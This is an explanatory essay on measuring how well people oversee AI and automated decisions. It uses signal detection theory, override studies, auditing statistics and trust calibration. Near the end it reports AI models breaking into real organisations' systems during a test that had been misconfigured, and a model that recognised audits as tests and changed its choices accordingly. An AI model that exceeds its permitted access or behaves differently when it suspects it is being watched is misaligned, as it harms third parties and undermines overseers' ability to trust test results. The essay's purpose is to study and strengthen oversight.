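Signal detection theory uses the two rates to measure how well a reviewer can tell bad cases from good ones and, separately, how readily the reviewer rejects cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, applies the theory to checking AI output.

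The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad cases look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary, so some good cases look worse than some bad ones. If we plot the impressions for good and bad cases, we get two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer picks a cutoff and rejects whatever looks more suspicious than that. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them:

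d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

criterion = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell good from bad at all. A positive criterion means the reviewer needs strong evidence to reject anything.

The inattentive reviewer has H = F = 3%, which gives a d′ of 0. The perfect reviewer's d′ is infinite, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each number of cases, which gives H = 30.5/31, F = 0.5/971 and a d′ of about 5.4.

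The best cutoff for rejecting a request depends on how common bad requests are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 3% of requests are bad, good ones are 32 times as common. When both mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer should reject a request only if its appearance is at least 32 times as likely in a bad request as in a good one. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who follows this rule catches only 23% of bad requests and approves 99% of all requests. If approving a bad request is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the cutoff falls to 1.6, and the same reviewer should catch 78% of bad requests and approve 87% of all requests. A high approval rate can therefore come from a capable reviewer with the right cutoff, and a change in the rate may reflect new stakes rather than a change in the reviewer's ability to tell good requests from bad.

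Accuracy has the same weakness as the approval rate. If half of all cases are bad, a reviewer who rejects 93% of the bad cases and 31% of the good ones is right 81% of the time, and so is one who rejects 69% and 7%. Both have a d′ of 2, but the first rejects far more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI overlook such differences, including those caused by how a tool presents its advice. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate.

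Calculating d′ requires both rates from the same people doing the same task. Yan (2026) reports both in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In one part of the experiment, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied every action of an AI assistant over a simulated day. The assigned tasks required 11 of the 18 actions, and the other 7 went beyond them. Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the required actions. With H = 59.6% and F = 5.9%, d′ is about 1.8 and the criterion about 0.7. Participants distinguished the two kinds of action fairly well but leaned towards approval.

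One action accounts for a good part of participants' misses. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for, and 88% approved. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, participants blocked 68% of the overreach, and d′ rose to about 2.0. Some may have thought calling the airport was a good idea. Yan separates what the task required from what the participant wanted. An approval can be a mistake by one standard and sensible by the other, so any hit rate depends on which cases someone has decided to count as bad.

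### Alarms and silence

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting as though there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is acting as though there is no problem when the alarm stays silent. In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance on how often silence is right.

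People can respond very differently to the same alarm when it flags a decision and when it doesn't. Suppose an insurer adds software that flags claim decisions likely to be wrong. Of 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong, and the software flags 40 of those along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only about 30% of its 135 flags are right, but 98.8% of the 865 unflagged decisions are correct. An examiner could reasonably doubt most flags and leave almost every unflagged decision alone. A manager could conclude that she distrusts the alarm after seeing only the flags she dismissed, or that she trusts it completely after seeing only the claims she didn't open.

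How people respond to alerts and how they behave when there is no alert aren't fully independent in practice. Experiments have found that false alarms affect both.

A permission prompt interrupts the user like an alarm, but it appears before harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. A user who approves it both accepts the agent's proposal and dismisses a warning. If nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, users learn that a prompt doesn't signal danger. When they then approve actions without heeding the prompts, their behavior looks exactly like high trust in the agent.

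### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that used known bad cases. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the commands through its automated check, a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user, and this blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures allow a full comparison:

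| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers added little to the automated check. They blocked 5% (6 of 116) of the commands it allowed and 15% of those it blocked.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in an announcement that the automated check would become the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and developers say they approve more readily when damage is contained. People guarding their own files might do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

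Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment measures how often the group notices such commands, not how often any individual does. A rate of 13.6% could mean that every tester notices about one dangerous command in seven, or that about one tester in seven notices all of them and the rest notice none. An employer would respond differently in each case.

The comparison also lacks false alarm rates, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Those figures imply a d′ of about 3.6. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any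 overreach that nobody noticed.

For people, the nearest thing to a false alarm rate is the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary use. Combining it with the testers' hit rate of 13.6% gives

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.136) − Φ⁻¹(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

This is only an illustration because it combines paid testers' hit rate (H) with ordinary users' false alarm rate (F), and some of the prompts that ordinary users reject really are bad. The testers' d′ would be about 1.2 if their own false alarm rate was 1%, but only about 0.2, close to guessing, if it was 10%.

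The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell in longer sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. The decline also doesn't show that people became worse at recognising danger. If their false alarm rate, the share of safe commands they blocked, fell from 3% to 0.5%, that would account for the whole decline with no change in d′. They could still tell the commands apart as well as before, but would be rejecting only the most alarming ones.

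In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The rate for plans is strong evidence that users don't approve everything they are shown. But the difference between the rates doesn't measure how much more carefully they examine plans, because a plan is easier to read than a command, is more likely to differ from what the user had in mind, and is often rejected simply to ask for changes.

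Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval, and 2.4% of those with the automated check, as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier.

### What experienced users do

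In the company's earlier usage data, automatic approvals and interruptions both rose with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, this was over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

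Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust".

It also gives reasons for caution. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may only reflect the time people take to change their settings. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Software is unusually easy to test and review, so the pattern may not appear in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. People who dislike the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have liked it more from the start.

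The rise in interruptions might not reflect closer attention. Suppose, as an extreme case, that users interrupt only sessions running on automatic approval, and that turns are spread evenly across sessions. New users would then interrupt 25% of turns in those sessions (5% divided by 20%) and experienced users about 22% (9% divided by 40%). The overall rate would nearly double even though people watched each automatic session no more closely. Real behaviour is surely less extreme. A fairer test would compare interruption rates within automatic sessions and check how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped.

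### Overrides and the outcomes nobody sees

To judge whether an override was right, we need to know what would have happened without it, and often nobody finds out. If an examiner stops a payment because she suspects fraud and the family gives up, the insurer may never learn whether the claim was honest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the outcomes needed to judge the decisions exist for only some cases, and the decisions themselves determine which ones.

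*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem in a study of bail decisions. In a large American city, an algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and judges could override it. The law required judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

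If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all or none of the detained defendants would have behaved well.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this down using the court's nearly random assignment of cases, which means that judges see similar defendants but differ in how many they release. The researchers used misconduct rates across strict and lenient judges to estimate what the rate would be if a judge released everyone below a given risk score. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This separates skill from leniency, much as signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers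 to release more people will perform as well as it does, while one who ranks defendants differently will do better or worse.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who outperformed the algorithm apparently made better use of information it lacked, such as signs of mental illness or drug problems.

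The more and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have told from an override log which judges to listen to. Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that after judges heard a case in which someone already on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges' release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 points, while the more skilled judges showed no such drop.

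The conclusions depend on the extrapolation to judges who release everyone, and on misconduct being the right measure of a good decision. A judge who detained people for a purpose other than preventing misconduct would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues found similar results with other extrapolation methods and other definitions of misconduct, which makes it less likely that either choice produced the result.

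Medical studies take a more direct approach by having experts grade the overrides. When a doctor prescribes electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of the warnings on average, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

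In one study from that review, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Graders considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones, a difference that can't be inferred from the override rates.

Other studies had similar results. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, graders examined 496 overrides of warnings about drug combinations and found 68% appropriate. Some of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and only 29% of 289 graded overrides were appropriate. The doctors in that study who overrode most often dismissed 95% of their warnings, compared with 79% for the others, but their overrides were only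 slightly less likely to be appropriate.

Grading partly avoids the selective labels problem because it doesn't require waiting for an outcome, but it replaces the outcome with an expert's opinion. Poly and colleagues report that graders generally agreed with each other, but the graders worked from guidelines, medical records and the reasons that doctors gave, and may have made the same mistakes. Grading only the overrides also leaves out the alerts that doctors accepted, so it shows how many overrides were right but not how many accepted alerts should have been overridden.

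### What a sound estimate needs

The insurer could measure Anna's hit rate with seeded errors, which are known bad decisions placed among the real ones. The seeded errors have to resemble the errors that matter. If she catches wrong refusals on window claims, that is only weak evidence that she would notice the system misreading silt damage. With 20 seeded errors and a hit rate near one half, the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction, and it takes about 100 seeded errors to reduce this to 10 points. Where errors are naturally rare, seeding that many in a short time would raise the share of bad cases, which might make her more suspicious. Someone also has to remove the seeded errors before any letters go out.

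Unlike seeding, audits can measure the share of decisions that are bad. Another examiner, with all the facts and plenty of time, decides a random sample of claims again without knowing what Anna did. The sample must include both decisions she approved and decisions she overrode, or the selective labels problem returns. An audit of 300 flood claims would find about 60 wrong decisions, enough to estimate the hit rate roughly without seeding. If only 3% of decisions were wrong, the same audit would find about 9, which is too few, so rare errors require seeding as well.

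Neither method shows whether Anna approved a claim because of the system's influence or her own judgment. To find out, the insurer needs her answer from before she saw the system's, which Guo and colleagues' reliance level also requires. Papantonis and Belle collected such answers in an experiment where 112 people predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000, and stated their confidence, before getting help from a model. Having employees work out every claim themselves first would defeat the purpose of automation, so an employer would do this only for a sample.

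An approval shows more confidence in the system when an error would cost £50,000 than when it would cost £50, so an insurer that knows the stakes can use them to estimate an examiner's confidence. Suppose opening a claim to check it takes £10 of Anna's time and catches 80% of errors, and she does so only when a wrong decision would cost more than £250. If she is weighing costs sensibly, she must think the system is wrong about 5% of the time, because £10 / (0.8 × £250) = 5%. The insurer can compare this with the probability she gives when asked directly. It can also repeat the estimate during the day. If her threshold rises to £1,000 by late afternoon, the same formula implies that she thinks the system is wrong only 1.25% of the time. But if the kinds of claim are the same and she has had no news about the system, she is more likely to be tired than more confident.

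## How confidence should change when conditions change

Suppose Anna learns the true outcome of each flood claim soon after the system decides it. She starts out 95% confident in the system and wants her confidence to follow the evidence. How fast her confidence should fall depends on how she assumes the flood claims relate to the older ones.

### Adding new cases to the old record

The simplest assumption is that old and new claims are alike. The system then has one fixed accuracy, which Anna doesn't know, and every claim it has ever decided is equally good evidence about it. Statisticians handle this situation with Beta–Bernoulli updating. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy:

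confidence = (S p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

In the formula, p₀ is Anna's confidence before the new cases, and c and f are the numbers of new decisions that were right and wrong. S is the strength of her earlier belief, measured as the number of cases it is worth. The formula models her belief about the system's accuracy as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose two parameters start at S p₀ and S(1 − p₀). Each right decision adds one to the first parameter, each wrong decision adds one to the second, and her confidence is the mean of this distribution.

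Two people who are both 95% confident can respond differently to the same error. Someone who has seen 19 right decisions out of 20 should drop to 90.5% after one more error, while someone who has seen 950 out of 1,000 should drop only to 94.9%. Biswas and colleagues estimate S, the number of observed cases a person's confidence is equivalent to, by asking people what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer. If Anna says one error would lower her confidence from 95% to 90%, her S is 18.

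The order of the outcomes makes no difference under this formula. A record of 1,000 claims with 50 errors scattered through it gives the same confidence as one in which the only errors are the last 50 decisions. Treating the two records alike is reasonable if the system's accuracy is fixed, but badly misleading if it changes.

Suppose the system was wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims before the flood and is wrong on 20% of claims after it. After n flood claims, Anna's pooled estimate of the error rate will be about (50 + 0.2n) / (1,000 + n). Her estimate won't pass 6.25%, the rate above which checking a claim saves more than it costs, until she has seen about 91 flood claims, about 18 of which the system got wrong. It won't reach 15% until she has seen 2,000 flood claims.

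A longer record makes this worse. If the system had been right on 9,500 of 10,000 earlier claims, it would take about 910 flood claims to pass the threshold.

### Letting old cases fade

Anna could give recent claims more weight. One way is to update her estimate of the error rate after every claim like this:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × outcome

An error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0. A claim from 100 claims ago counts for about 37% as much as the latest one, so her estimate mostly reflects roughly the last 100 claims. Her estimate will on average pass 6.25% after about 9 flood claims, however long the system's record is.

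But even when accuracy stays at 95%, the estimate is above the 6.25% threshold about a fifth of the time. Two errors in a row raise it from 5% to 6.9%, and a system that is wrong on 5% of claims will regularly make two in a row. A memory of roughly 1,000 claims would reduce that share to under 1%, but Anna would then need about 87 flood claims to notice the fall in accuracy, hardly fewer than with the pooled record.

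### Testing for a change

Fading memory treats every day as equally likely to bring a change. But Anna knows there has been a flood, so she can test whether the system's accuracy has fallen since then. Suppose the system is either still right on 95% of claims or now right on only 80%. An error is four times as likely at 80% accuracy (20% against 5%), so each error quadruples the odds that accuracy has fallen. Each right decision multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

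If she starts with odds of 1 to 100 that accuracy has fallen, and it really has dropped to 80%, she will reach even odds after about 33 claims. On average, these include 6.6 errors and 26.4 right decisions, which together multiply the odds by about 100. The length of the earlier record doesn't affect this calculation. A record of 10,000 claims makes her surer that the old accuracy was 95%, but it doesn't offset the evidence from the flood claims.

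She should start checking once the probability of a fall in accuracy exceeds one in twelve, well before even odds. Her expected error rate is 5% plus 15 percentage points times that probability, so it passes 6.25% at that point. Reaching this probability takes about 16 claims on average.

| Method | Flood claims needed to pass the checking threshold, after 1,000 earlier claims | After 10,000 earlier claims | How often it passes when nothing has changed |
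|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled record | 91 | 910 | Hardly ever |
| Fading memory, about 100 claims | 9 | 9 | About a fifth of the time |
| Fading memory, about 1,000 claims | 87 | 87 | Under 1% of the time |
| Test for a fall to 80% | 16 | 16 | At most an 11% chance of ever doing so |

A weakness of the test is that Anna must choose in advance how large a fall in accuracy to look for. If she tests for a fall to 80% but accuracy has dropped only to 90%, the errors are too rare to outweigh the right decisions, and her odds of a fall will on average go down. She would become increasingly certain that all was well while the system made twice as many errors as before. A test designed for a drop to 90% avoids this, but it needs about 220 claims to go from odds of 1 to 100 to even odds, because smaller changes are harder to detect.

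The result also depends on when Anna starts counting. If she had begun the same test 1,000 claims before the flood, the good decisions in that period would have pushed the odds so low that it would take about 670 flood claims just to bring them back to where they started. The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum, a method for inspecting factory output. Anna would keep a running score using the logarithms of the same multipliers, adding 1.39 for each error and subtracting 0.17 for each right decision. She would never let the score fall below zero, so right decisions could cancel earlier errors but not later ones.

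If she sets the alarm at a score of 4.6 (the logarithm of 100), four errors within nine claims are enough to trigger it. If accuracy falls to 80%, the alarm comes about 30 claims later on average. While accuracy stays at 95%, false alarms occur about once every 1,800 claims. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but longer delays. Page judged a scheme by the average number of items between alarms, both when quality is good and when it is bad.

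Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid having to name a particular fall. Their method keeps a probability for every possible "run length", the number of cases since the last change. With each new outcome, it does the following:

1. It works out how likely that outcome was under each run length, using only the cases in that run.
2. It splits each run length's probability between two possibilities, that the run goes on and that a change has just ended it. The share that goes to a change is the hazard rate, the chance of a change at any given moment.
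3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The forecast averages the error rates predicted for each possible run length, each weighted by its probability. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the current run covers the last 1,000 claims, with a 5% error rate, and a 30% chance that it began with the flood, with a 20% error rate, the expected error rate is 9.5%.

After a change, the method begins again from its starting assumptions, with few cases to go on. Adams and MacKay tried it on rock measurements taken while drilling a well, where the readings jump between layers, and the forecasts became less certain immediately after each jump. Anna should also become less certain once she concludes that the system has changed, because she knows less about it than she did before the flood, even if the first few flood claims go well.

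The method assumes that what was true before a change is no help in predicting what will be true after it. That may be reasonable for layers of rock, but it is too strong for an insurer's software, because the flood hasn't made the software any worse at handling window claims.

### How often changes happen

All these methods need an estimate of how often conditions change. Adams and MacKay supplied one by hand for each dataset, expecting a change about every 250 trading days in share prices and about every 1,000 weeks in a record of coal-mining disasters.

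The rate can also be learned from experience. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, describe this using a learning rate, the fraction of each surprise that goes into the new estimate. In the pooled record, the learning rate shrinks as cases accumulate and is about 1 in 1,000 by the time the flood comes, while in the fading memory it stays at 1 in 100. Behrens and colleagues argue that the learning rate should be high when conditions change often, because recent outcomes are then the best guide to the next one, and low when conditions are stable.

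Behrens and colleagues asked people to guess repeatedly whether blue or green would win. In one phase, blue won 75% of the time for 120 trials. In the other, the favoured colour won 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. The researchers also built an ideal learner, a computer model that estimated blue's chance of winning, how often that chance changed, and how likely the rate of change was to stay the same. After the 120 stable trials, the model put a high probability on blue's chance being 75% and staying there. When blue's chance fell to 20%, the model was still uncertain after 15 trials whether this was an unlucky run or a real change. After another 25 trials, it concluded that the chance had changed. It also put a higher probability on further changes from then on, so it would respond faster to the next one.

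The 18 participants adjusted their learning rates in the same direction as the model. This was easier for them because they learned the right answer after every trial and went through several switches in about an hour. An insurer's examiner may see only one flood in ten years. She can still roughly estimate how often the system's accuracy changes by counting the events that could have changed it, such as software updates, court rulings, new products and storms, and checking how many did.

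The starting estimate of the chance that the system has changed can be rough. In the test for a fall to 80%, an estimate that is ten times too low delays the point of even odds by only about 16 claims. But no evidence can correct an estimate of zero, so an examiner who is certain that the system can't have changed will put every error down to bad luck.

### Auditing as confidence rises

The figures so far assume that Anna finds out whether each decision was right. If the insurer audits only one decision in ten, reaching even odds takes about 330 claims instead of 33. At 500 claims an hour, that takes only 40 minutes if they are all flood claims, but the system makes about 66 errors in that time, 50 more than it would have made before. If the insurer audits one in a hundred, reaching even odds takes about 3,300 claims, and the system makes about 660 errors in the process.

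If it audits nothing, Anna never finds out, except through complaints. This is how trust can cut off its own supply of evidence. As her confidence rises above 93.75%, checks stop paying for themselves on the claim in front of her, so she stops making them. From then on she sees no more outcomes, and her confidence stays where it is whether or not the system deserves it. Too little confidence is easier to put right while the system stays in use, because an examiner who checks everything soon sees how often it is correct. (If she gives up on the system altogether, she learns nothing either.)

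Checking a decision also gives information about later ones, so it is useful even when it is unlikely to correct an error. People should therefore audit less as their confidence rises, but they should not stop.

Factories have followed this principle for a long time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by the engineer H. F. Dodge, in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction until one is defective, then goes back to checking every item. Suppose the insurer required 30 right decisions in a row and then audited one in ten. Examiners would check about a third of claims when the system is wrong on 5% of them and about 99% when it is wrong on 20%. The plan responds quickly and needs no estimate of how often conditions change. But checking a third of claims is expensive at a 5%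 error rate, and it happens because a single error brings back full inspection, even though one error at that rate is little evidence that the system has got worse.

*A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a scheme that samples at a constant rate and keeps a cumulative sum like Page's. Inspectors speed up only when the sum triggers an alarm, and then collect data as fast as they can until the alarm lifts or they stop the process. This seems to suit the insurer better, since the extra work is done when there is already some reason for suspicion.

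Auditing takes a lot of reviewers' time. If an examiner can redo six claims an hour and the software handles 500, auditing one claim in ten takes more than eight full-time examiners, and auditing one in a hundred takes slightly less than one. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a firm whose software moves between more and less reliable periods and whose reviewers work through a queue. Under the best policy, the firm sends more cases to reviewers when the software gets worse. Past a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can maintain the firm's safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. In the model, the firm always knows how reliable its software currently is, but a real firm has to use some of the same reviewers' time to find out.

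A small calculation gives an idea of the right amount. Let an error cost 20 and an ordinary check cost 1, as before, and suppose an audit costs 2 but finds every error. At a 5% error rate, an audit recovers 1 on average, so its net cost is 1. After a fall to 80% accuracy, each decision that goes unchecked costs 2.2 more than it would with checks. If the insurer audits a share a of decisions, it takes about 33/a decisions to notice, at a total cost of about 73/a. With one such change every N decisions, the cost per decision is

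a + 73/(aN)

This is lowest when a = √(73/N). If conditions change once every million decisions, or about once a year, the insurer should audit about 0.85% of decisions. It would then notice a fall after around 3,900 decisions, or a working day. If conditions change every 10,000 decisions, it should audit about 8.5%. Because of the square root, changes that are a hundred times rarer justify a tenth of the auditing. The estimate leaves out false alarms and counts all errors as equally harmful, and a firm with more to lose from delay should audit more.

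How the insurer groups the results also matters. If flood claims make up a tenth of all claims and their accuracy falls to 80%, the overall error rate rises only from 5% to 6.5%. An examiner who looks only at the overall rate needs about 2,100 audited claims to reach even odds that accuracy has fallen, even if she knows exactly how large a rise in errors to look for. If she tallies flood claims separately, she needs 33 of them, or about 330 audited claims in all. She could reduce that total further by auditing flood claims at a higher rate, as long as she picks them at random.

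### Which past cases still count

A change rarely makes the whole record worthless. What Anna can keep depends on what has changed.

| Change | What she can keep | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new mix of familiar claims | The accuracy for each type of claim | Reweight the types to match the new mix |
| More dishonest claims, of the usual kinds | The accuracy on honest claims and on dishonest ones | Reweight the two groups |
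| A new rule about what the insurer owes | The record on claims the rule doesn't touch | Restart for the claims it does touch |
| A type of claim the system has rarely met | The record on similar types, as weak evidence | Restart with a low S |
| A new version of the software | The record of the old version, in part | Discount it |
| More harm from each error | Everything | Keep the same confidence and lower the threshold for checking |

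Reweighting takes the least effort. Suppose the system is right on 97% of honest claims and 60% of dishonest ones, and 5% of claims are dishonest, so it is right on about 95% overall. If a fraud ring triples the share of dishonest claims to 15%, overall accuracy falls to about 91.5%. Anna can calculate this without waiting for new outcomes, but the result depends on the new dishonest claims resembling the old ones. It is also less certain than the old average if it gives a large weight to a type of claim that was rare in the record.

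To discount a record, Anna can lower S in the updating formula. If she thinks 1,000 claims decided by the old version should count as about 100 decided by the new one, her estimate stays at 95%, but she will pass the checking threshold about ten times sooner if the new version is bad. Choosing the discount is difficult, but the insurer can do better than guess by running the new version on old claims. If the two versions reach different decisions on 2% of the old claims, the new version's error rate on the whole set is at most 7%, because it can be wrong only where the old version was wrong or where the two differ. An examiner can find out whether the new version is better or worse by reviewing the 2%.

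Resetting confidence completely can be an overcorrection. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for someone who knows nothing is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Anna would then be 50% confident in the first flood decision and would need 15 right decisions in a row before she stopped checking. This ignores the system's record on burst pipes, which also cause wet floors and ruined furniture. It seems more sensible to start with confidence somewhat below the accuracy on burst pipes and give it the weight of perhaps ten cases, though there is no formula for how similar the two kinds of damage are.

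Anna's most dangerous mistake would be to reweight the record when she should restart it. If a court has changed what the insurer owes for slow leaks, the record on slow leaks shows accuracy under the old law, and reweighting it gives a figure that is precise but just as out of date. The incoming claims won't reveal such a change, so Anna should discount the record at least somewhat until audits have ruled one out.

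### Lowering confidence before any errors appear

Anna can lower her confidence in the system before she sees it make a mistake. The odds of 1 to 100 used above would suit an ordinary week, but the first claim for sewage in a ground-floor room is evidence that this week isn't ordinary. Suppose the insurer reviews earlier kinds of claim that were new to the system and finds that it decided about 95% of claims correctly for half of those kinds and about 80% for the other half. Anna should then start at even odds, which makes her confidence in the system's first flood decision 87.5%. Her expected error rate of 12.5% is twice the threshold for checking, so she should check flood claims from the first one.

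This lower confidence needn't last. If the system is right on 95% of flood claims, checking about 26 of them will on average bring the expected error rate back under the threshold. The precaution therefore takes little extra work, and she does that work when she learns the most from each check.

How far Anna's confidence should fall depends on how well the system handled new types of claim in the past. If it had handled nearly all of them well, she would have little reason to worry about this one. Even if flood claims are new to her, the developer may have trained the system on thousands of them from other insurers. A more worrying case is a claim that looks ordinary to an examiner but differs from the training data in a way she wouldn't notice or think important.

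### Records from tests

Much of the evidence about a new system comes from tests, and conditions change when the system is put into use. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Testing before release had given the company no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

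Another problem arises if the system can tell it is being tested. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

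The discount applied to test results can range from slight to total, depending on how often a faulty system can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a sound system would pass every test and a faulty one would fail half. A faulty system then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests, so ten passes reduce the odds of a fault about a thousandfold. If a faulty system recognises four tests in ten and behaves well in those, it passes each test 70% of the time and all ten about 3% of the time, so ten passes reduce the odds only about 35-fold. If it recognises every test, passing is no evidence of soundness, however many tests it passes.

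For this reason, a modest number of audited decisions from ordinary use can be better evidence than a long list of passed tests. The insurer can choose claims for audit at random after the system has decided them, so the system cannot tell which ones will be checked. The insurer can wait until then because it can usually correct a wrong decision on a claim. When nobody can undo an action, even one error may be too many, so finding out after 33 cases is too late.

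## How people revise their confidence in practice

When people find out straight away whether an AI was right, they usually adjust their confidence in the right direction, though often not far enough. Without that feedback, they judge the AI by other signs, such as whether it agrees with them.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI that misstates its confidence. They gave 200 people recruited online 50 trials each. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's guess at which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

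The AI was right half the time in every version of the experiment, but its confidence meant different things.

| The AI's stated confidence | Best rule for believing it | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | When it states more than 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | When it states more than about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | When it states more than about 25% | 62% | 88% |
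| Reversed | When it states less than 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who followed the best rule from the start would have been right about 97% of the time. Participants came fairly close in the first three versions, after about nine minutes of practice.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a straight line on a scale of log odds. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), and their logarithm is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. If c is the confidence the AI states and v is the probability the participant gives to its being right, then

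log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

The intercept b is the participant's baseline trust, and the slope w is their sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. A participant with b = 0 and w = 1 takes that confidence at face value. If w is 0, they ignore it, and if w is negative, they treat high confidence as a bad sign. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. They therefore gave the AI a 29% chance of being right when it stated 10%, a 65% chance when it stated 50%, and an 89% chance when it stated 90%.

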